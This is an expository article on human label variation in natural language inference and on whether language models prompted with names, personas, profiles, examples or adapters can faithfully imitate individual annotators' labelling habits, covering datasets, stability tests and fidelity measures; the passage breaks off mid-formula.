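# Can language models imitate a particular annotator? Persona prompts and labelling habits

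## Annotators, labels and ways of telling a model whom to imitate

Annotators are people who assign labels to texts, and researchers use their labels to train and test language systems. An annotator may mark a comment as offensive, rate how polite a request is, or decide whether one sentence follows from another. Two annotators with the same instructions often choose different labels for the same text. Large language models can now do much of this work, and some researchers have begun to ask whether a model can imitate a particular annotator by reproducing that person's labelling habits, the tendencies that recur across many texts.

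Much of the evidence comes from a task called natural language inference (NLI), in which an annotator reads two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, assumes the premise is true, and decides what it implies about the hypothesis. In one item, the premise is that "the original wax models of the river gods" are on display in a museum, and the hypothesis is "Thousands of people come to see the wax models." Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, asked a group of annotators to label this item and explain their choices. One chose "neutral" because the premise contains nothing about visitor numbers. Another chose "entailment" because museums generally draw many people, so thousands probably do come.

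Entailment means the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction means the premise makes it false, and neutral means it does neither. Neutral texts can still be closely related, as these two are. The two annotators differ over how much ordinary knowledge of museums may fill a gap in the text, though neither misread it, and the question allows both answers. Jiang and colleagues asked whether the hypothesis was "most likely to be true", "most likely to be false" or possibly either. Someone who relies on "most likely" can count a museum's usual crowds as enough, while someone who wants support in the text cannot. A third annotator chose both entailment and contradiction, reasoning that a museum needs visitors to stay open but that a big one might have better things to look at than wax models.

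### From the majority label to human label variation

The wax-model item comes from MNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus. Its five original annotators all chose neutral. When Jiang and colleagues collected new labels, neutral received 73% of the weight, entailment 23% and contradiction 4%. Neutral is the majority label both times, so a dataset that keeps only the majority label does not record that some people thought the crowds were likely.

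For a long time most datasets kept only that label. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) traces this practice to the assumption that each item has one true answer, the "ground truth". On that assumption, disagreement is noise, and reducing it improves the data. The assumption is also convenient, because a standard classifier trains towards one target per item and accuracy requires one correct answer. It is sensible for some questions, such as whether a picture contains a bird, on which people rarely disagree.

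Statisticians refined the majority vote but still sought a single answer for each item. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of the field (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), describes a family of models that goes back to Dawid and Skene in 1979. These models assume a hidden true label *z*ᵢ for each item *i*. The probability that annotator *j* gives the label *y*ᵢⱼ is then *p*(*y*ᵢⱼ | *z*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ), where *a*ⱼ describes the annotator. Often *a*ⱼ is a table of how frequently that person gives each label for each true label. Someone who over-uses neutral would show up clearly in such a table, but researchers estimate it only to correct for such habits and recover *z*ᵢ.

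The change came partly from collecting more labels. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) had 50 crowdworkers label each of nearly 500 NLI items, and Plank reports that they found plausible variation in at least a fifth of their data. Nie and colleagues (2020) built ChaosNLI, with 100 labels for each of about 3,000 items on which earlier annotators had not agreed well. The new annotators were still split on most of those items. If the earlier disagreement had come only from lapses in attention, 100 labels per item should have settled far more of them.

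Plank proposed the term "human label variation" for differences between annotators' labels when each label reflects a plausible reading. She preferred "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. Some differences are still errors, as when an annotator clicks the wrong button, but a table of labels does not show which ones. Majority voting also raises a fairness problem. Xu and Jurgens point out that it can hide minority perspectives and, on hard tasks, let the majority outvote the few experts.

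Only some of the variation in labels is useful for imitating a particular annotator. Xu and Jurgens sort the sources of variation into the data (an ambiguous sentence), the task (unclear guidelines, a finer rating scale) and the annotators themselves. An ambiguous sentence may split any group of annotators, but imitation depends on whatever each annotator brings from one item to the next. To study that, researchers need to know who gave which label, so Plank urged dataset builders to release each annotator's labels. Few datasets, however, report much about the annotators.

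By 2025, predicting one person's labels had become part of a public competition. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, set entrants two tasks on the same four datasets. One was to predict how a group of annotators' labels would be distributed. The other was to predict the label an individual annotator, identified by a code, had given an item.

### VariErr and LiveNLI

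Research on this question often uses two NLI datasets because they pair labels with reasons and record which annotator gave them. Annotators in both datasets wrote their explanations while labelling, so nobody else added them later to justify a "correct" label.

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) wanted to separate variation from error in *VariErr NLI*. They drew 500 MNLI items at random from ChaosNLI and gave them all to the same four annotators, who were master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round. They could choose more than one label, or "I don't know", and explained each label they chose in one sentence. This produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs.

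The same four people did a second round at least a month later. They saw all the label-explanation pairs for each item, including their own, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. This produced 7,732 judgments. A label counts as an error if none of the people who wrote an explanation for it still accepts their own explanation.

For example, one item has the premise "Students of human misery can savor its underlying sadness and futility" and the hypothesis that these students "will be delighted to see how sad it truly is". One annotator chose entailment, reasoning that savouring implies delight. Two chose neutral, and one of them wrote that the students might be delighted or might be tortured by what they saw. The fourth chose contradiction, taking "savor" to mean understanding rather than enjoyment. In the second round, the annotator who had chosen entailment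 kept that label. Of the two who had chosen neutral, one kept it and the other switched to entailment. The annotator who had chosen contradiction rejected their own label. Entailment and neutral therefore both count as valid labels, and contradiction counts as an error.

The repeated design is valuable for studying individual annotators. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which treats labelling as a form of measurement, uses VariErr as its case study because the two rounds let researchers estimate an item's difficulty separately from differences between annotators. But ChaosNLI includes only MNLI items on which the original annotators disagreed, so VariErr contains far more disputed cases than ordinary text would. Its four annotators, most of them students of the same subject, are also a narrow sample of readers.

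LiveNLI, the dataset that Jiang and colleagues built and the source of the wax models item, has fewer items and more annotators. It contains 122 MNLI items, each with at least ten annotations, from 48 native English speakers hired through the labelling company Surge AI. Only two or three of the five original annotators had agreed on 110 of the items, while all five had agreed on the other 12. Annotators could again choose several labels. They highlighted the words that mattered to them and explained their choices in free text, producing 1,415 explanations.

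A LiveNLI annotator labelled about 29 items on average, which is not much to learn a habit from. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore picked the four workers with the largest overlap, who had 115 items in common, and studied them alongside the four from VariErr. The two datasets share only 15 items, so the eight people can be compared directly only on a very small scale. Weber-Genzel and colleagues number the VariErr annotators from 1 to 4, while Hong and colleagues number them from 0 to 3.

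### Five ways to condition a model

A model that accurately imitated several annotators could label new items cheaply and preserve the disagreement between them. A model that grades other systems' answers could reflect the judgment of particular people instead of an average. If the imitation is inaccurate, a dataset may present one model's reading as the readings of four people, and labels produced with a persona may misrepresent a social group's opinions.

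Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, state the problem as estimating *P*(*y* | *x*, *r*), the probability that annotator *r* gives item *x* the label *y*. A prompt can't contain a person, so the model needs some representation of *r*. Without one, the best estimate is *P*(*y* | *x*), the spread of labels across all annotators. The five methods below differ in how they represent *r*.

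The simplest is a bare name. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, put this instruction above the premise and hypothesis:

> You are Annotator_2. Follow this annotator's specific language style and reasoning habits.

The prompt does not connect the name to anything the person has done. Unless the model has memorised the published annotations, it has no information about that person's labelling habits, which is why Chen and colleagues use the prompt as a baseline. If the labels change when "2" becomes "3", the model has shown sensitivity to the prompt but not fidelity, which requires labels that match the target annotator in ways that other annotators do not share.

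A demographic persona describes the annotator by traits such as age, gender, race or education. Leonardelli and colleagues distribute VariErr with each annotator's gender, age, nationality and education, which is enough for a prompt like this one (the details are invented):

> You are a 25-year-old woman from Germany with a master's degree. Label the following pair.

*Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) defines persona-based prompting more broadly, to include psychological profiles. Under either definition, the prompt contains facts about the person but none about their labels. The model has to rely on its training to link being a 25-year-old German with choosing neutral, which can introduce stereotypes. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) raises the concern that personas misrepresent identities and flatten differences within groups,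 and Sorensen and colleagues have a similar concern about any method that sorts annotators by shared traits. Two people who fit the same description also get the same prompt, however differently they label. This could easily happen with VariErr, whose annotators were classmates.

A behavioural profile is a written summary of how someone labels. A short one might run:

> This annotator chooses neutral when a detail is missing and often writes "It is not clear whether".

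Using a profile usually takes two steps. A language model first summarizes a sample of the annotator's past items and labels. Then the same model or another one receives the summary with a new item and predicts the label. Sorensen and colleagues call the summary a "value profile" because they work mostly with opinions, hate speech and moral judgments, where a person's values plausibly drive the rating. They note that the summary could also come from a survey of the person. The word "values" doesn't fit the dispute over the wax models well, because that dispute is about how much an annotator demands from the text. For NLI, Chen and colleagues therefore ask for a summary of label bias, use of evidence, strictness and typical wording, based on 50 annotations. A person can read and correct a profile, but the model predicting the label can't use anything the profile leaves out.

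Example prompting, or in-context learning, skips the summary and shows the model the past labels themselves. Chen and colleagues introduce them with one line:

> Here are examples of this annotator's previous labels and explanations.

The prompt lists 50 items, each with the annotator's label and reason, followed by the new item. If the target were the annotator who thought that savouring implies delight, the "human misery" item could be among them, with the label "entailment" and that explanation. The model's parameters don't change, so it has to infer the annotator's habit from the examples, and the choice of examples may therefore matter. One team in the LeWiDi competition gave its model ten examples per annotator and compared choosing them by similarity of meaning with choosing them by label. Examples are also easily combined with the other methods. Chen and colleagues test a prompt that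 contains both a profile and the 50 annotations it was based on.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Researchers train it further on one annotator's labels, so that those labels become more probable for the items that came with them. In practice they often leave the original parameters alone and train a small set of additional ones, an "adapter", which they can attach or remove. Chen and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each VariErr annotator, on between 251 and 282 annotations per person. The prompt no longer needs a name:

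> You are a human NLI annotator. Follow your learned language style and reasoning habits.

The adapter now holds everything specific to the person. Chen and colleagues add a second stage of training, in which the model sees pairs of responses to the same item, one from the target annotator and one from someone else, and learns to prefer the target's. They treat the other response as less typical of the target, not as wrong.

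Fine-tuning is the most demanding method for the researcher, who needs hundreds of labels from each annotator and must store a separate adapter for each one. A new annotator with only a handful of labels provides little data for training, though a few examples may still fit in a prompt. For someone who has never labelled anything, the researcher has only a name or a description to use, unless that person agrees to fill in a survey.

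## Whether an annotator's habits are stable enough to imitate

A single label cannot show that an annotator has a habit, because a habit has to recur. The label may reflect the text, a mistake, or a choice the annotator would make differently next week.

On some items, an annotator's habits have almost no effect on the label. In one VariErr item, the premise gives an official's telephone number as (202) 512-8581, and the hypothesis gives it as (555) 512-8581. All four annotators chose contradiction, so their labels give no evidence of their individual habits. Such agreement is common. All four annotators gave the same label on 44% of the VariErr items that Hong and colleagues compared.

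Mistakes are harder to exclude. One item's premise is that "they" made little effort to convert local people in Asia to Christianity. An annotator labelled the item as both entailment and contradiction, and justified entailment by writing that "the speaker does not understand", although the item has no speaker. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues later showed the explanation to the four annotators, all of them rejected it, including the one who wrote it. Anyone can make such a mistake once, but if someone misunderstood the guidelines and made it on every similar item, it would look like a habit in the data, and a model trained on those labels would learn it.

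Annotators also differ on items that could go either way. One premise describes an author's hunches about what goes wrong in managing agencies, and the hypothesis is that those hunches weren't realistic. Annotators 0, 1 and 2 chose neutral, while Annotator 3 chose contradiction because the author offers possible evidence. The same split appears in an item about a "wholesome-looking" woman, whom the hypothesis describes in garbled but clearly negative terms. Hong and colleagues picked these two items as illustrations, so they are only weak evidence that Annotator 3 tends towards contradiction, and the full set of labels is a much better test.

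### Label shares and the reasons behind them

Hong and colleagues counted how often each annotator used each label, and sorted the explanations by type of reasoning using LiTEx, a taxonomy with eight categories. The two most relevant here are "absence of mention", for explanations that point to missing information, and "inferential knowledge", for those that draw on what the reader would expect from experience. The table gives percentages of each annotator's label-explanation pairs.

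| Annotator | Pairs | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Absence of mention | Inferential knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VariErr 0 | 432 | 29% | 52% | 19% | 44% | 14% |
| VariErr 1 | 446 | 30% | 56% | 14% | 38% | 18% |
| VariErr 2 | 482 | 21% | 59% | 20% | 28% | 30% |
| VariErr 3 | 439 | 31% | 44% | 25% | 33% | 12% |
| LiveNLI w1 | 140 | 39% | 34% | 26% | 27% | 20% |
| LiveNLI w4 | 153 | 40% | 26% | 34% | 9% | 54% |
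| LiveNLI w7 | 144 | 28% | 52% | 20% | 26% | 26% |
| LiveNLI w8 | 128 | 41% | 28% | 30% | 23% | 16% |

In VariErr, neutral makes up 44% of Annotator 3's labels, the lowest share, and 59% of Annotator 2's, the highest. These figures cover only items that all four people labelled, so the difference isn't due to Annotator 2 receiving vaguer texts. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because a gap of 15 percentage points is large for two people with more than 400 labels each. Annotator 3 also has the highest share of contradictions, which is consistent with the two items above. The spread is wider in LiveNLI, where w7 chose neutral twice as often as w4, though on far fewer items.

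*Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) reports that 83% of responses in LiveNLI contained a single label, although annotators could give more than one, and that much of the variation came from differences between individuals who each made a clear choice. Some of the variation might still come from annotators who hedged by giving several labels.

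The annotators' reasons differ even more than their labels. Annotator 0 pointed to missing information in 44% of explanations, while Annotator 2 did so in only 28% and relied on inferential knowledge in 30%. Explanations about missing information usually go with neutral labels, yet Annotator 2 chose neutral more than anyone. Annotator 2 gave about 285 neutral labels and only about 136 explanations of that kind, so even if every one of those explanations accompanied a neutral label, more than half of the neutral labels must have had some other justification. For Annotator 0, missing information could account for nearly all of the neutral labels. Two annotators can therefore both favour neutral for different reasons, and a model that learned only how often they chose it would not learn that difference.

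The categories should be read with some caution. Hong and colleagues describe Annotator 3 as relying more on world knowledge, yet in their own counts for VariErr, this annotator has the lowest share of inferential knowledge. They also allowed only one category per explanation, although people often combine reasons.

### From one annotation to fifty

Chen and colleagues asked whether such differences are stable enough for a model to learn. They began with how often pairs of VariErr annotators agree, using Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance:

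κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the proportion of items on which two people agree, and *p*ₑ is the proportion on which they would agree if each chose labels at random but kept their usual label shares. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With the shares in the table, Annotators 2 and 3 would agree on about 38% of items by chance. The six pairs of annotators had kappas between 0.31 and 0.41. A kappa in that range would mean that Annotators 2 and 3 gave the same label to roughly 57% to 63% of items. By comparison, two people who independently sorted 100 VariErr explanations into the LiTEx categories had a kappa of 0.79.

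Stable habits could produce moderate agreement, but so would four careless people labelling partly at random. Chen and colleagues therefore checked whether each annotator differed from the others in consistent ways across items. They measured 20 features of the explanations, including length, quotation marks, negation and modal words such as "might" and "could". Annotator 0 wrote the longest explanations on average, and Annotator 2 used modal words and the first person most.

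To test whether such differences could arise by chance, Chen and colleagues shuffled the annotators' names within each item 5,000 times. Among the four explanations of the hunches item, for example, the one Annotator 0 wrote might be relabelled "Annotator 2". After a shuffle across the dataset, each name stands for a random mixture of people, while the texts are unchanged. The annotator's identity accounted for an average of 3.9% of the variance in a feature in the real data, against 0.6% in the shuffled data. At most one shuffle in 5,000 matched the real figure. Fifteen of the 20 features remained statistically significant after a correction for testing so many at once.

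The differences are therefore real, but 3.9% is small. Most of what varies between explanations has nothing to do with who wrote them.

An annotator's habits are hard to detect in explanations mainly because the content shared by explanations of the same item hides the smaller personal differences. Two explanations of the wax models item will both mention museums and visitors, whoever wrote them. Chen and colleagues turned each annotation into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and trained a classifier on 250 items to name the annotator. When the embedding covered the premise, hypothesis, label and explanation together, the classifier was right 42% of the time on the other 250 items, compared with 25% for guessing.

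To reduce it, Chen and colleagues made one embedding of the premise and hypothesis, *E*₀, and another of the label and explanation, *E*₂. They then removed the part of *E*₂ that points in the same direction as *E*₀:

*E*₄ = norm(*E*₂ − (*E*₂ · *E*₀)*E*₀)

The dot product measures how far *E*₂ extends in the direction of *E*₀, and "norm" rescales the result to length 1. What remains should reflect more of the annotator's response and less of the item. As a check, the researchers tried to reconstruct *E*₀ from each representation. They recovered about 50% of its variance from the original embedding but only 4.5% from *E*₄. With *E*₄, the classifier identified the right annotator 56.5% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 44% for Annotator 1 to 66% for Annotator 3.

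That accuracy is well above chance, but the classifier is still wrong almost half the time. Chen and colleagues also averaged the embeddings of several annotations by the same person, each about a different item, and trained the classifier on these averages. Accuracy rose to 79% with groups of five annotations, 92% with 20 and 96% with 50.

Averaging works because the habit is present in every annotation, while the content changes. Suppose each embedding is the sum of a part *h* that belongs to the annotator and a part *c*ᵢ that belongs to item *i*. The average of *m* embeddings is then

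*h* + (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₘ) / *m*

The first part stays the same size however many annotations are averaged. The item parts point in different directions and partly cancel, so if they are unrelated, their average over *m* annotations shrinks in proportion to 1/√*m*, to about a seventh of its original size with 50 annotations. The same happens with plain labels. One neutral label hardly distinguishes Annotator 2 from Annotator 3, since both give many. But in 50 labels, Annotator 2 would use neutral about 30 times and Annotator 3 about 22 times, and random variation would typically change each count by only three or four.

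The 96% is less solid than it looks. For each annotator, Chen and colleagues drew 160 test groups of 50 annotations from a pool of only about 230, so the groups overlap heavily and are far from independent. But the test items were new to the classifier, so it had to rely on something that carried over from one set of texts to another.

A second dataset, R2, gave a clearer result. Four annotators scored 500 pairs of Quora questions from −5 to 5 for how closely the questions in each pair paraphrase each other. Leonardelli and colleagues give the example "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?", which received scores of −1, −3, 5 and 4. Chen and colleagues found that one annotator gave low scores to 59% of the pairs, while another gave high scores to 79% of the same pairs. The classifier identified the annotator from a single annotation 87.5% of the time, and from groups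 of ten annotations every time. An 11-point scale leaves people more room to differ than three labels do, so a strict or generous scorer is easy to spot.

A classifier's accuracy does not show what the habits are. Chen and colleagues also described the annotators' behaviour by hand and compared these descriptions with profiles written by language models. Recurring traits include how an annotator checks evidence, handles uncertainty and reacts to missing detail. These traits are interpretations, but some fit the counts well. Annotator 2 often uses "might" and "could" and gives many explanations based on inferential knowledge, which suggests a reader who chooses neutral after thinking of other possibilities. Chen and colleagues do not attribute the differences to demographics, education or personality, and four annotators would be too few to do so.

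### Style, and the small number of annotators

The classifier might be picking up how people write rather than how they judge. On the hunches item, Annotators 1 and 2 both chose neutral and explained that the information was missing. Annotator 1 wrote "It is not clear how realistic the hypotheses were", and Annotator 2 wrote that the judgment "is not given in the context". On the item about the woman, Annotator 1 again began with "It's not clear" and Annotator 2 again ended with "is not given in the context". These phrases are enough to tell the two annotators apart, even though their judgments were the same both times.

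Chen and colleagues tested for this by predicting *E*₄ from visible markers such as length, punctuation, quotation and use of the first person, and then subtracting the predicted part. The classifier still identified the VariErr annotators from groups of annotations 98% of the time, the same as before. Accuracy stayed at 98% when they also removed what they could predict from modal words, hedges and words repeated from the item.

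This rules out the crudest explanation, that the classifier identifies annotators only by how much they write. Style could still contribute, because the method removes only what a linear model can predict from a fixed list of features, and a favourite phrase can survive that. Chen and colleagues accept this, and interpret the result as a mixture of how people frame a judgment and how they tend to write. The 96% is therefore good evidence that the four annotators are recognisable, but weaker evidence that they can be recognised by their decisions. The label shares and reasoning categories are better evidence about decisions, because neither depends directly on a person's favourite phrases.

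The small number of annotators is a more serious limit. The classifier had to choose between only four people, and among 400, several would probably label and write almost alike. Chen and colleagues do not assume that annotators in a larger group would be as easy to separate. The four LiveNLI annotators add some variety, but they were unusually active workers and may not be typical.

The four VariErr annotators are enough to show that stable differences between annotators can exist. They had similar training and worked from the same instructions, which should have made them more alike than four strangers, but they could still be told apart. This suggests that the differences aren't confined to unusual pairs of people. These datasets don't show how many annotators have habits this clear.

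### When people label the same item twice

All the tests so far compare a person's labels on different items, so they don't establish whether the person would give the same label to the same item again. Researchers rarely check this. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. Many of those studies repeated the items within a single session, when people may remember their answers.

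They then ran their own experiment, in which sixteen crowdworkers labelled 50 items from each of four datasets twice, two weeks apart. The researchers had chosen items on which earlier annotators disagreed.

| Task | Same person, two weeks apart | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Offensive language | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Sentiment | 69.2% | 63.6% |
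| Whether a phrase refers to something | 80.5% | 76.2% |

On the NLI items, people changed more than a quarter of their own labels, but they still agreed with themselves considerably more than with others. This gap matters for imitation because if annotators were interchangeable, they would agree with others about as often as with themselves, apart from any effect of memory. The gap is 14 percentage points for NLI and between four and six for the other tasks, so NLI may offer more to imitate than tasks that people usually consider more subjective. With 16 people and 50 items per task, that ranking is tentative.

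Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two measures together to explain disagreement. They would count an item as subjective if people contradicted each other but not themselves, and as ambiguous if people did both. By this scheme, 20% of the NLI items were subjective and 48% were ambiguous. But when two researchers classified the items by reading them, their classifications did not match the scheme, and they often disagreed with each other. It seems hard to tell whether disagreement on a single item comes from personal habit or from ambiguity.

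Annotators labelling hate speech show similar consistency on average, but individuals vary much more. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) had 22 people decide twice, two to eight weeks apart, whether texts were hateful. They repeated 74.5% of their labels overall, but individuals ranged from 20% to 91.6%. Since guessing between two answers would give about 50%, the person who scored 20% may have confused the answer options, whose order the researchers varied. The majority label was more stable than individual labels overall, staying the same for 88.4% of the texts. Combining many people's labels cancels some of their inconsistency, just as averaging over many items makes one person's habit clearer.

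Numerical ratings have the same problem, but to a lesser degree. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), five people rated ambiguous images twice. The average correlation was 0.788 between a person's earlier and later scores, and 0.673 between different people's scores. Part of the apparent difference between people is therefore variation within each person. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two texts twice on a five-point scale. They repeated their exact score in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity, and never changed it by more than one point. For a dataset like R2, requiring an exact match may make both people and models look less consistent than they are.

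Models can also be too consistent. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), a person who sorted news articles by topic twice scored about 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. GPT-4o scored 0.93. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, found a larger difference in a harder task. A reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role, then repeated the work weeks or months later. The reader's labels agreed with their earlier ones at a kappa of only 0.17 to 0.29. When three models repeated the task, their kappas were 0.50 to 0.85. This second comparison is weak evidence because it had only one reader and the models repeated the task almost immediately.

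Self-agreement limits how well any model can predict a person's labels, though the limit is a little higher than the raw self-agreement rate. Suppose someone would label a certain item neutral 80% of the time and entailment 20% of the time. Two independent attempts would match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. A model that always predicted neutral would be right 80% of the time, but one that reproduced the person's inconsistency would be right only 68% of the time. In general, if a person repeats a proportion *r* of their labels, the best possible accuracy lies between *r* and √*r*, provided that the two attempts are independent and the person's tendencies haven't changed. For the NLI items in the crowdworker experiment, this gives a ceiling between 73% and 85%.

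The ceiling for the VariErr annotators may be different. In the second round, when they judged the explanations, they upheld 88.6% of their own label-explanation pairs. They upheld 94% of their neutral labels, compared with 84% for entailment and 82% for contradiction, so careless mistakes are unlikely to explain why neutral was so common. But they could see all the earlier answers, so they may have accepted some labels they would no longer have chosen and dropped others after reading a better argument.

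An annotator can change individual labels without changing their overall habits. Annotator 2 could switch some items from neutral to entailment and as many others from entailment to neutral, and still choose neutral for 59% of all items. To test whether the habits are stable, researchers would have to give the VariErr annotators the same items again without showing them any earlier answers, then compare both the individual labels and the overall share of each label.

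## What counts as a faithful imitation

Even if an annotator's habits are stable, imitating them could mean several things. The model's labels might change when the prompt describes someone else. The model might use each label about as often as the annotator does, or give the same labels to the same items. Its labels might also resemble the annotator's more than they resemble anyone else's. A model can meet several of these criteria without reproducing anything particular to that annotator.

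Ada, a hypothetical annotator, labels 60 of 100 NLI items neutral, 25 entailment and 15 contradiction.

### Labels that change with the prompt

Sensitivity is the easiest property to measure. A researcher runs the model on the 100 items once with a prompt describing Ada and once with a prompt describing another annotator, Ben, then counts the labels that differ. Suppose 30 do. The count doesn't use the labels Ada and Ben actually gave, so it can't show whether the changes brought the model closer to either of them. Some of the 30 might differ even between two runs of Ada's prompt. Still, a model needs some sensitivity, because it can't imitate two people who label differently if it gives the same labels for both.

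An early study of demographic prompts, *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2023), treated sensitivity and accuracy as separate questions. Later work on surveys shows that a persona can strongly affect a model's answers without making them closely match the person's. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 personas, each from the recorded traits and values of one participant in the European Social Survey. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, answered 15 attitude questions as those people. The persona accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variance in the models' answers as in the participants' own, but the models' answers correlated at only 0.26 to 0.28 with those of the matched participants.

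The models' answers were much closer to the average answer for people with the same profile, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.59. The participants' own answers had a correlation of only 0.44 with that average. The models' answers lacked most of the variation found among real people with the same profile.

### Matching the label shares

A model could copy Ada's label shares perfectly and still ignore the texts. Suppose it picks labels at random, choosing neutral 60% of the time, entailment 25% and contradiction 15%. The probability that it gives the same label as Ada is

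0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 0.36 + 0.0625 + 0.0225 = 0.445

The model therefore matches 44 or 45 of Ada's labels on average. This is the chance agreement in Cohen's kappa, so the model's kappa is 0. Having the same label shares limits agreement only loosely. A model with the same shares as Ada could match all 100 of her labels, or as few as 20 if it gave all 40 of its entailment and contradiction labels to items she called neutral.

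A model can also match a group's overall label shares without matching those of its members. About 53% of the four VariErr annotators' combined labels are neutral. A model that chose neutral 53% of the time for each annotator would match that figure but over-use the label for Annotator 3 and under-use it for Annotator 2. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026) reports the same problem in simulations of people's activities in an office. On all 13 measures, the error was smaller when the researchers pooled everyone's behaviour before comparing it with the real data.

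A prompt that better reproduces the distribution of a group's answers does not necessarily match individuals better. In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) predicted how 1,392 people in South Korea would rate the accuracy of true and false claims about COVID-19, and scored how well each person told the two kinds of claim apart. One prompt included five other people's answers as examples and asked for all the ratings at once, while another had no examples and asked for one rating at a time. The prompt with examples came closer to the real spread of scores, with an error of 0.23 against 0.48, but its predictions matched individual people less well, with a correlation of 0.18 against 0.31.

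### Matching individual labels

Agreement on individual items is a stricter test, but a model can still do fairly well by always choosing the most common label. A model that always answered neutral would match 60 of Ada's labels, 15 more than the model that copied her label shares. Its kappa would again be 0, because the agreement expected by chance would also be 60%.

Always predicting the most frequent label is a useful baseline, and some systems fail to beat it. In the LeWiDi competition, Leonardelli and colleagues found that this baseline had an error of 0.345 on VariErr. Two submitted systems were about level with it, at 0.343 and 0.345, while the best reached 0.124. The score treats each of the three labels as a separate yes-or-no prediction, so it isn't the proportion of items a system got wrong. On an irony dataset with 506 annotators, only the winning system was significantly better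 than the baseline.

A model that gives every item its majority, or consensus, label can get a high kappa without imitating a particular annotator. Suppose the consensus is neutral for 55 items, entailment for 27 and contradiction for 18, and Ada agrees with it on 70. Chance agreement is about 42%, so the model's kappa with Ada is 0.48, higher than for any pair of VariErr annotators. But the model would give the same labels if it were imitating Ben, and it is wrong on all 30 items where Ada disagrees with the consensus, which are the items where her habits are easiest to see.

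*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared people's answers in 19 new studies with those of "digital twins", models prompted with each person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions. Its accuracy score depends on the distance between the two answers, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation with the matched person |
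|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Model, same prompt for everyone | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Model, 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Model, the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only 0.014 higher than that of a model given no information about the individual. The correlations separate the methods better, though even the highest is weak. Peng and colleagues calculated them for each question, across people. An earlier study of digital twins calculated them for each person, across questions, and reported much higher values. With that method, a model's score also rises if it predicts the answers most people give.

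Average agreement may also hide which annotators a model fails to predict. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested several kinds of model on a large collection of datasets with rating scales and found that the models generally performed better on annotators who tended to agree with others. A good average is probably least informative about annotators with unusual habits, who are the most interesting to imitate.

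### Comparing one annotator with another

Judging fidelity requires a comparison with other annotators, which is easy to get wrong. The table shows invented results for the consensus model and for a model that imitates people to some degree. Each number is the number of matching labels out of 100.

| Model | Labels produced for | Match Ada | Match Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Ada | 70 | 75 |
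| Consensus | Ben | 70 | 75 |
| Imitating | Ada | 66 | 58 |
| Imitating | Ben | 57 | 71 |

When the consensus model is asked to imitate Ben, its labels match Ben's better than Ada's because Ben is the more typical annotator. Its labels for Ada match Ben's just as well, so this is not evidence that the model imitates him. A better test compares the model's labels with the same person's each time and changes only whom the prompt asks it to imitate. The imitating model matches 66 of Ada's labels when asked to imitate Ada and 57 when asked to imitate Ben. If there are enough items to rule out chance, that difference shows that the information about Ada moved the labels towards hers, even though the consensus model matches more of her labels.

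The size of the gap also depends on how much Ben's labelling differs from Ada's. If it differs a lot, even a crude hint that she is cautious might produce a gap. Comparing Ada with annotators who label much as she does is a harder test.

### The measures used by Chen and colleagues

Chen and colleagues evaluate labels and explanations together, mainly with four measures. The simplest is label accuracy, the proportion of items on which the model gives the target annotator's label. It has the weaknesses of any item-by-item agreement measure, and it doesn't assess the model's reasons, which may not improve when the labels do. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) found that, on hate speech, 11 of 21 personas significantly improved one model's labels, but none significantly improved its choice of the words that justified them.

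For style, Chen and colleagues use the same 20 features of explanations as in their study of human annotators. For each feature, they calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

*D* = Σ *p*(*b*) log(*p*(*b*) / *q*(*b*))

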